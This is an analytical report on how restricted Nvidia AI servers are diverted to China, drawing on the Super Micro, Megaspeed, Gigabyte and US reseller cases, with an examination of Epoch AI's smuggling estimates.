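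An inspector who only matches serial numbers against an invoice can mistake a replica with the right sticker for a real server. Powering up a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the replicas, but new servers often sit in their boxes for a while, so unpowered stock was plausible. The quantity should still have looked odd, because chips lose value as newer models appear, and a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them had good reason to switch them on.

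The number of dummies also gives a rough indication of how many servers were diverted. A B200 server cost very roughly $300,000 in the United States in mid-2025, so $510 million would have bought about 1,700 of them. If thousands of dummies each stood in for one missing server, servers worth more than $510 million were missing by August. This inference is loose because Company-1 also bought older models and the group may have made more dummies than it needed.

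### The unnamed company and the state of the case

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it is OBON, a Bangkok company that had launched Siam AI, Thailand's national cloud provider. They also said that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Siam AI says it was not involved, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

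Import records make it more believable that OBON is Company-1. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause and rose in April and May 2025, which fits the indictment's account of Company-1. Alibaba's alleged role rests on the anonymous sources alone.

Under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea makes it very hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish how much hardware reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw's lawyers can also argue that Sun had reason to accept the government's version because he hoped for a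 shorter sentence.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The company's response could produce documents that help the defence, the lawyer argued, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court in October. (The Star reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, which is difficult to square with that.)

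Super Micro's independent directors said in August 2026 that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The second finding carries little weight, since a scheme like this one works by selling to a buyer who is not banned. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. Gerut also notes that an internal inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no diversion, although prosecutors say servers were already being diverted at the time.

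### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore had brought charges over a similar arrangement a year before the US indictment. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled Super Micro and Dell about who would end up with servers the companies supplied. Two of the men held senior posts at Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was an official Nvidia partner. In March 2025 prosecutors told the court that the transactions came to about $390 million. The charges alone do not establish that any server reached China.

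Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. His government did not know then whether Malaysia was their final destination. The investigation had started with an anonymous tip.

Singapore's prosecutors charged the men with fraud. Like those in Keelung, they did not charge a breach of US export rules. A conviction would show that a buyer lied to Dell and Super Micro about the end user, but it would not require proof of where the servers ended up. American prosecutors have to connect their defendants with China, although on a conspiracy charge they can do that by proving an agreement to send goods there.

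Aperia's status as a partner also bears on how reliable Nvidia's approval is as a sign of compliance. The Star reported in May 2026 that two official Nvidia partners headquartered in Singapore had drawn government scrutiny over alleged chip-trade violations. Nvidia replied that it expects strict compliance from its partners and that its own checks have led to prosecutions.

### Megaspeed and the chips Nvidia did not count

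Megaspeed, another Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, bought even more. Its imports came to about $4.6 billion and included at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. That is at most about $34,000 a chip, a believable price for chips already built into servers. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips.

The 50,000 chips in between would fill 6,250 servers, more than 80 times the number that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. But the chips Nvidia did not count are not necessarily in China. According to Huang, Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, so Nvidia may have missed machines that were where they should have been. Others may have been in transit or with lawful customers. Import records can also count a server twice if a company moves it between subsidiaries in different countries, and Megaspeed had several such subsidiaries. The gap warrants investigation but can't reliably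 show how many chips were smuggled.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia was refused entry to some sites, so Huang's statement that the company had found no proof of smuggling does not rule out smuggling there.

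The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). That month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the two departments. No charges had followed by late November 2026.

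Nvidia's decision came a month after the government's request, which suggests that the request prompted it, though Nvidia may already have been reviewing the account. The decision's effect is also uncertain, because a "no sell" list binds Nvidia, while server makers and distributors hold their own stock. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included Giga Computing, a unit of Gigabyte. Some of that hardware must have arrived after June 2025. It could have been older orders or parts that need no licence, but investigators will presumably want to know why deliveries continued.

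### Who owned Megaspeed?

Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as the location of its chips, because the US licence requirement also covers buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If Megaspeed had such a parent, unlicensed sales to it would have broken the rules even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia.

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton told the Commerce Secretary that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. The US government's listing of Megaspeed includes the alias 7Road International. The alias suggests a common origin but does not show who controlled Megaspeed when it was buying chips.

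Alice Huang took a controlling stake in Megaspeed in 2023, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, and the company says she left in August 2025. Huang is a Chinese businesswoman, but that alone would probably not trigger the requirement. Investigators would need to show that she held the stake for a Chinese company, or that one was above her in the ownership chain. US officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects this, and the US Attorney General has said the Justice Department has not confirmed it.

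Reports in November 2026 that she had an affair with Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related, also raised the question of whether Nvidia had treated Megaspeed leniently. Democratic lawmakers are looking into what influence Nvidia had over the Commerce Department's investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### The blacklisting

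On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a licence. The other six are Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS will refuse licence applications by default. Goods already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

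The Commerce Department said it listed the companies because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. It can list a company on such a suspicion without proving that any diversion took place, so the listing does not settle the criminal case. The listing does show that officials took the risk seriously, though they acted nearly two years or more after Commerce opened its inquiry and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several other departments had supported a listing for months and that the decision was Commerce's.

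Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that adding Megaspeed to the Entity List changes much. Commerce did not apply the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the list's restrictions to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so McGuire argues that Megaspeed can still obtain them on much the same terms as before. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers advanced chips worldwide, and an Entity List company that applies for a licence will now face a presumption of refusal.

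Tom's Hardware seems to be right about the H100 and anything faster. Footnote 4 would matter mainly for weaker foreign-made chips that fall outside that rule, which is the loophole the article's title refers to. A company that has trouble getting B300s might still want these weaker chips.

### The rack in Shanghai

Four days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg reported that an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 system made by Gigabyte was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The system is a single rack in which 72 Blackwell chips work together, as many as in nine ordinary AI servers. Jensen Huang had argued that such a rack would be hard to smuggle because of its size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET.

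Reporters found the rack through its serial numbers, which appeared in Chinese financial documents. A Shanghai company had pledged it as collateral for a 96 million yuan (about $14 million) bank loan, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026). The borrower had little reason under Chinese law to hide the rack from a bank.

Gigabyte checked the numbers and said on 30 November that it had shipped the rack, which it called a sample unit, to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It said it had obtained every export permit it needed and that the customer had signed a commitment not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte would not name the customer. It has asked for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the customer if it finds a breach. It also said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, and that neither US officials nor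 Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

The serial numbers are unusually direct evidence because the manufacturer itself matched a machine listed in China with a sale to Malaysia. They are slightly weaker evidence than someone seeing the rack, since a dishonest borrower might have pledged a machine it did not have, and the Super Micro case showed that a serial number can be separated from its server. But it is much more likely that the rack was in Shanghai, because a borrower faking the pledge would have needed the genuine serial number of a rack sold to an unrelated buyer in Malaysia.

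It is not known who sent the rack there. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted it. Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer is not among the seven companies on the Entity List, but declined to say whether Megaspeed had been a customer. The strongest link to Alice Huang is the data centre. Reuters separately found records showing that companies connected with her had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise finance, much of it listed at the same site. The records do not show that all of this equipment was restricted, so the rack remains the best-documented item.

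Gigabyte says its checks consisted of permits, written promises and a rule against renting computing power to Chinese-backed firms. It could not have learned from any of these that the rack had moved. The company made a few more small deliveries to the same customer afterwards. It now plans to check buyers' origins and shareholders more closely, which would help against a front company but not against an established Malaysian firm that decides to resell. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share what it knows about them, so that the authorities can monitor where the chips go. The request implies that the government lacked this information.

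### How much each case establishes

Only the Super Micro case has produced a known admission of guilt. The table separates claims supported by an admission, official statement or matching record from those that remain accusations or guesses.

| Case | Best-supported facts | Alleged or suspected | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | Sun conspired to break export controls and obstruct justice (guilty plea) | Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang ran the scheme; at least $510 million in servers went to China | How much of the other $2 billion went there, and to whom |
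| Aperia | Servers went from Singapore to Malaysia (minister's statement) | The accused lied to Dell and Super Micro about the end user | Whether the servers left Malaysia |
| Megaspeed | Imports of $4.6 billion; a US criminal investigation | Diversion to China; control by a Chinese company | Where the chips outside Nvidia's count are |
| Gigabyte rack | A system sold to Malaysia appears in Shanghai loan papers | The Malaysian customer broke its promise | Who moved the rack, and how |

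The cases involving the most money do not necessarily have the strongest evidence. Megaspeed's case involves the largest total value of imports, but nobody has publicly traced a particular Megaspeed chip to China. The Gigabyte rack is worth far less, and its movement between two places is the best documented, but no one has been charged over it. If the Malaysian customer resold the rack in good faith to a local firm that then sent it on, even the breach of contract might be harder to prove than it seems.

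Adding the $2.5 billion, $390 million and $4.6 billion could overstate smuggling, because some of the purchases may never have left Southeast Asia. Any estimate of smuggling depends on the share that did. The sums may also overlap, because Super Micro supplied both Company-1 and the buyers in the Singapore case, and the dates of the two cases partly coincide.

Sellers' routine checks uncovered little of this on their own. Super Micro's auditors stopped shipments to Company-1 more than once, but people inside the company allegedly got the holds lifted. An anonymous tip started the Singapore inquiry, and Commerce officials noticed Megaspeed. The Shanghai rack was discovered because its holder wanted a bank loan and wrote down the serial number. Traders who sell a few servers at a time for cash leave no such record.

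## How do smaller smugglers and resellers supply buyers in China?

Most public information about the smaller traders comes from US court files. Between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced at least five cases against people who bought, or tried to buy, Nvidia hardware from American suppliers, allegedly for China. The accused mostly ran or used small firms, including a dormant shell company and one registered as an estate agent. Two of the cases involve large sums, about $160 million in one and more than $300 million in the other.

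### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, owned a Houston company called Hao Global that had been dormant since 2014. In October 2024 it started buying AI chips. According to Click2Houston (2025), a local news site, the company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $23,000 a chip.

Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, The Wire China reported in March 2026, based on the court papers. His first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, and came to $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so this lie was simpler than Flying Tiger's, which required a machine room. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's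 warehouse in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that appears to belong to a Shenzhen firm, Shengda. Fortune Global sent Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February. The case's only known link to Taiwan is that the Chinese buyers sent some of their payments through intermediaries there, as they did in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia.

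After Atlanta, the group allegedly began disguising the chips. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer whose New York company maintained computers for internet cafes and karaoke businesses, is accused of running the work through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. Workers at warehouses around New York covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a fictitious brand. Investigators found five such shipments. The paperwork listed the goods as "adapters". The exporters sent them to Canada, and they probably went on to China from there.

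In May 2025 someone told BIS about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents quietly removed the chips, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million to get the chips back, if a team could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspectors. They opened the boxes, compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels, and were satisfied. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled account. Agents detained the goods the next day, when three trucks came to collect them.

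Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. He faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so the account of the relabelling and the ransom is still mostly an allegation.

The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* includes attempted exports in its headline figure of $160 million, so that figure is not the value of what reached China. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips, which would be roughly 2,200 chips at Hsu's average price. The first order, of at most 480 chips, is the only one with a documented flight to Hong Kong. It is unclear how much of the remainder was delivered. Hsu was also not the only supplier, since some of the New Jersey pallets had come from a vendor in Massachusetts.

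Many of these chips were H200s. The Justice Department publicised the case in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell that model to China.

### Other resellers in the United States

None of the other four cases has gone to trial, as far as public records show, and one has probably produced a conviction.

| Case | Alleged period | Hardware | How far it allegedly got |
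|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 to July 2025 | At least 21 shipments, worth tens of millions of dollars | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, then China |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s, ten H100 supercomputers, 50 H200s | The A100s reached China; agents stopped the rest |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | Orders for 1,250 servers | Neither sale went through |
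| Earthmade Computer, California | Includes 2024 | Servers worth over $300 million | China, through Malaysia and Singapore |

ALX Solutions opened shortly after the United States began requiring licences for these chips. Prosecutors say its owners were Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports, citing court documents, that the chips included H100s. The forwarders named on the company's export papers never paid it. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a single Chinese firm in January 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. An investigator could see this mismatch by comparing the bank and shipping records, but customs officers normally see only the shipping records.

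The ALX case has probably ended in a short prison term. In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). In June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The place, charge and value all match the ALX case. If the defendant was one of ALX's owners, the sentence was a small fraction of the 20-year maximum. That may not deter many traders who can make more than $100,000 on a single server, though a conviction is a serious matter for someone living in the United States.

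Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li allegedly used their company Janford Realtor, which never sold any property, as a front to buy GPUs. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied the GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. The group found customers in China before placing its orders, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the group sent 400 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The alleged conspirators received more than $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors charged four people, who were arrested in November 2025.

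The most recent and largest of these prosecutions is that of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and he faces three counts, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight forwarders send them on. One purchase order covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list placed them on a shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

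That email is a strange thing for a smuggler to write, but he may have been answering an official's question, and an honest answer may have seemed safe because Malaysia had no specific law against re-exporting chips. The email is good evidence for 27 servers, but they account for less than 3% of the $300 million. Prosecutors also point to more than $176 million that Earthmade received in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which do not usually pay for their customers' cargo. An FBI official said that Lui sold to the Chinese government, but the emails and bank records described so far are evidence of where the servers went and offer little evidence of who bought them.

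Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers for China through companies in a third country, as larger buyers had done, but the sellers caught them. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian server maker in October 2023, on behalf of a company in Thailand. He certified that they were not for China and later paid more than $20 million in advance. Before a compliance review, he asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. An employee replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip maker could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. A second attempt in April 2024, for 500 servers and with a different Thai company, also failed.

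The paperwork in that order was much like that in the Keelung case. The difference seems to be that the staff who reviewed it were not in on the plan and looked for an actual customer in Thailand. The defendants were also careless. English wrote in a group chat that he had faked company documents "weeks ago", and they copied in a colleague from China. Prosecutors did not charge the three until March 2026, about two years after the first refusal.

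### Shipments that named the chips

American prosecutors mostly see goods that start in the United States. C4ADS looked for the trade further along the route by combining Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. Its September 2026 study identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in all, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one H100 server, so this appears to be a trade in single servers or a few boxes of cards.

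The method only finds exporters who wrote the name of a restricted chip on their paperwork. It would miss a box labeled "adapters" from a company called SANDKYAN. C4ADS therefore says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and the court cases support this. The $13.4 million it found over three years is less than a twentieth of what prosecutors attribute to Lui alone.

The records could also overstate the trade. C4ADS says chips "likely" reach Chinese users by these routes, and customs records show only what exporters declared, so a seller could have listed a more advanced model than the one shipped. But an exporter has little reason to falsely declare a restricted product on a form that officials might read, so most of the 50 shipments were probably genuine. Many traders named the chip openly, which suggests they did not expect anyone in Vietnam, India or Malaysia to stop them.

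### Brokers inside China

Chinese law allows the sale of these chips, and US agents cannot arrest a dealer in Shenzhen, so the risk falls mostly on the people who buy the hardware abroad and move it into China. Once a server is in the country, dealers advertise, show samples and issue contracts, as in any other wholesale business.

The best-known estimate of this market comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted AI processors had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration blocked the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces were selling B200s, mostly as complete eight-chip servers, to firms that supply data centres for Chinese AI companies. At the prices of the time, $1 billion would have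 bought 2,000 to 2,400 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips, which is more than twice the number Hsu agreed to buy over the course of his scheme.

Written contracts are better evidence than a dealer's claim, but they do not prove delivery. Distributors may also sell to one another before a server reaches a data centre, so adding up contracts can count the same machine twice. The newspaper's total covers only the months of the H20 ban, so multiplying it by four would not give a sound estimate of a year's trade.

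Brokers find stock in two ways. Some order for a customer who has already paid a deposit. Fortune Global paid Hsu this way, so he needed hardly any money of his own. Others buy in bulk and look for customers afterwards, which ties up capital but lets them promise quick delivery. Both methods depend on personal contacts. An employee of Yuan's parent company in Beijing described Fortune Global as a "best friend" of the firm when explaining why the firm was helping to recover the missing chips. Shengda, the Shenzhen company behind Fortune Global, advertised itself as a "one stop" logistics service for data centres with outlets in ten countries. It also claimed to be a certified Nvidia partner, although Nvidia's list of partners doesn't show this. A company that already ships servers legally has the warehouses, freight forwarders and customers that a smuggler needs.

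Many others seem to be occasional traders. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" with lawful trading businesses smuggle opportunistically after discovering that GPUs are more profitable.

Chinese universities and research institutes, many with ties to the government and the defence industry, also buy through small intermediaries. According to C4ADS, they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026 through companies without the proper credentials. They paid an average of about $30,000 a chip, compared with the roughly $23,000 Hsu paid in the United States.

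A broker's price has to cover the American price, each intermediary's cut and the machines that customs officers seize. If a trader loses a share *q* of the servers he pays for, his break-even price, leaving aside freight and commissions, is the purchase price divided by (1 − *q*). At the premium of about 50% in July 2025, he could lose a third of all shipments before losing money. At the prices of April 2026, $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, he could lose 45%. So seizures alone have to be very frequent to make the trade unprofitable, and a crackdown that raises the Chinese price partly compensates the remaining smugglers for their losses. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which matters much more to a trader in California than to a broker in Shenzhen.

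Prices also depend on which chip sales buyers expect Washington to allow. If Nvidia can soon sell a similar chip lawfully, a dealer holding smuggled stock may have to cut the price quickly. This is one reason to demand payment in advance, as the Huaqiangbei dealers did in November 2026. Buyers protect themselves by inspecting the goods before paying, and Yuan allegedly organised a team to do this.

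### Can smuggled servers run without Nvidia?

Nvidia refuses to support or repair diverted systems. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". After Lui's arrest, the company called smuggling a "losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*.

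Buyers of smuggled chips can still get Nvidia's basic drivers and programming tools, which are free to download and which Chinese engineers have used for years. Hardware faults are a larger problem. Chips that train AI models run almost without a break, and memory, power circuits and fans fail. A lawful customer can usually get a dead GPU replaced under warranty, but the owner of a smuggled one has to find someone to repair it.

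Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's restricted AI chips, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One, which had repaired gaming cards for 15 years, started on AI chips in late 2024 and was soon repairing up to 500 a month. It had a room for 256 servers where it tested repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. A repair cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. That is 6% to 12% of what Hsu paid for a chip, so repairing one costs far less than smuggling in another.

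The monthly figures come from the shop owners, who had no reason to understate their success. The shops worked mainly on H100s and A100s. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally before October 2022, but very few H100s could have entered China legally, because the controls arrived just as the H100 was coming onto the market. Several firms probably would not have invested in the equipment unless the machines were running long enough to wear out.

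A repair shop can keep one server or a few hundred running, at a price buyers evidently accept. Very large installations are harder to maintain because a fault in one linked chip can hold up the others, so the operator needs spare parts quickly and engineers who know the network. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, thinks schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that frontier developers want, but could serve research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters.

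The newest hardware may be harder to keep running. The repair shops that Reuters described gained their experience on cards and eight-chip servers. In a 72-chip rack like the one listed in the Shanghai loan papers, the processors share liquid cooling and a dense set of internal links. A technician who can replace a memory chip on an H100 may not be able to find a leak or a bad connection in such a rack.

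## How much restricted hardware has reached China?

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China, and the court cases cover only schemes that someone discovered. The most detailed estimate of the total is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published on 29 April 2026. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's, and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

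The number of physical chips is about 466,000, smaller than the total in H100 equivalents because a B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The Keelung case accounts for 592 chips. Epoch counts only hardware smuggled into China, not chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

Epoch estimated the quantity twice. One calculation starts from the diversion cases outside China, and the other from the dealers who resell chips inside it. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two should roughly agree. (A company that smuggles for itself through a shell company counts as its own reseller.)

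### Adding up the alleged cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that appear in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. It counts 1,776 chips for Alan Hsu's company, Hao Global, because the plea deal indicates that this many reached China, although Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000. Most of the other entries are allegations not tested in court.

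| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Singapore fraud case | 15,600 | 15,600 | 6% |
| Three sellers known from press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3% |
| Hao Global, ALX, Janford and two tiny cases | 3,800 | 3,500 | 1% |
| Epoch's total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows do not add up exactly because Epoch rounded them. The Singapore row combines two of Epoch's entries, $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for a man named Li Ming. Together they match the $390 million that Singapore's prosecutors gave.

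Epoch then corrects this total in two directions. Some allegations will prove false or exaggerated, so it assumes that about 80% of the alleged quantity is real, with a range of 61% to 94%. It also assumes that the known cases make up only about a quarter of all smuggling. A simple version of the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × accuracy ÷ detection rate

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 902,000 H100e

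Epoch's median for the diversion side is much lower, at 530,000, mainly because Epoch does not assume that all the hardware in the two largest cases reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers went there. The lower figure is based on an allegation in the indictment that most of the servers Company-1 ordered were diverted to China. For Megaspeed, Epoch's range runs from zero to all 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find.

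Using the midpoints of both ranges lowers the estimate for Super Micro to about 106,000 H100e and for Megaspeed to about 55,000. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to about 191,000, and the same formula then gives about 610,000. A result of 530,000 would require a starting total of about 166,000, so Epoch's simulation probably leans towards the lower part of those ranges.

Epoch's Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the 90% range, which can be no more reliable than the input ranges Epoch chose.

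### How much smuggling comes to light?

The detection rate affects the result more than any other input on the diversion side. The table applies the formula to the full list of allegations and to the lower starting total of 166,000 H100e.

| Share of smuggling detected | Starting from 282,000 | Starting from 166,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 221,000 |
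| 80% | 282,000 | 166,000 |

Epoch gives two ranges for this rate, 10% to 80% with a median of 25% in the body of the report, and 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5% in a footnote. The simulation probably used the footnote's range. If a range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its median is the square root of the product of its two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but about 28% for 10% and 80%. The choice of range has little effect on the central estimate, but it affects how low the total could plausibly be.

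Epoch bases the 25% partly on detection rates for other crimes, which it puts at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these than like drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace the earlier deliveries too. That seems reasonable, and the Super Micro indictment covers sales made two years earlier. But nobody can check the rate for chips by inspecting a random sample of Chinese data centres, as tax researchers can by auditing a random sample of taxpayers.

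The rate could also be higher, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers involves more people and leaves more records than one that moves a few. If big schemes are more likely to be discovered, the known cases will include a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers, and multiplying by four will overstate the total.

However, some investigations are not public yet. The Company-1 case became public only with the indictment, seven months after Commerce had the shipments stopped. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026, too late for Epoch's list to include his case, although some of his alleged shipments date from 2024. If his $300 million worth of servers cost about as much per machine as the 27 H100 machines in the court papers, they held roughly 8,500 chips.

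### Counting the dealers inside China

Epoch estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, a wider range because fewer journalists counted them that year. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but raises the upper limit to an annual rate of about 40,000 during the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, because the Financial Times reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that time.

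At the midpoints of these ranges, again on a logarithmic scale, about 75 dealers would have sold about 1,560 chips each in 2024, or roughly 117,000 in total. Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, so it divides by 0.82, which gives about 143,000. Its published figure for 2024, which also takes the diversion side into account, is 169,000.

The simulation produces higher figures than this shortcut because a few very large dealers can outweigh dozens of small ones. Epoch also had to decide how closely dealers' sales rise and fall together. Treating each dealer's sales as independent would make the range too narrow, because high and low guesses would cancel out, while assuming all dealers sold the same amount would make it too wide, because one extreme guess would apply to the whole market. Epoch combined variation shared by the whole market with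 separate variation for each dealer.

Epoch describes no correction for chips that dealers sell to one another, so the resale side could be too high.

The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion-based estimate ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combines them by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

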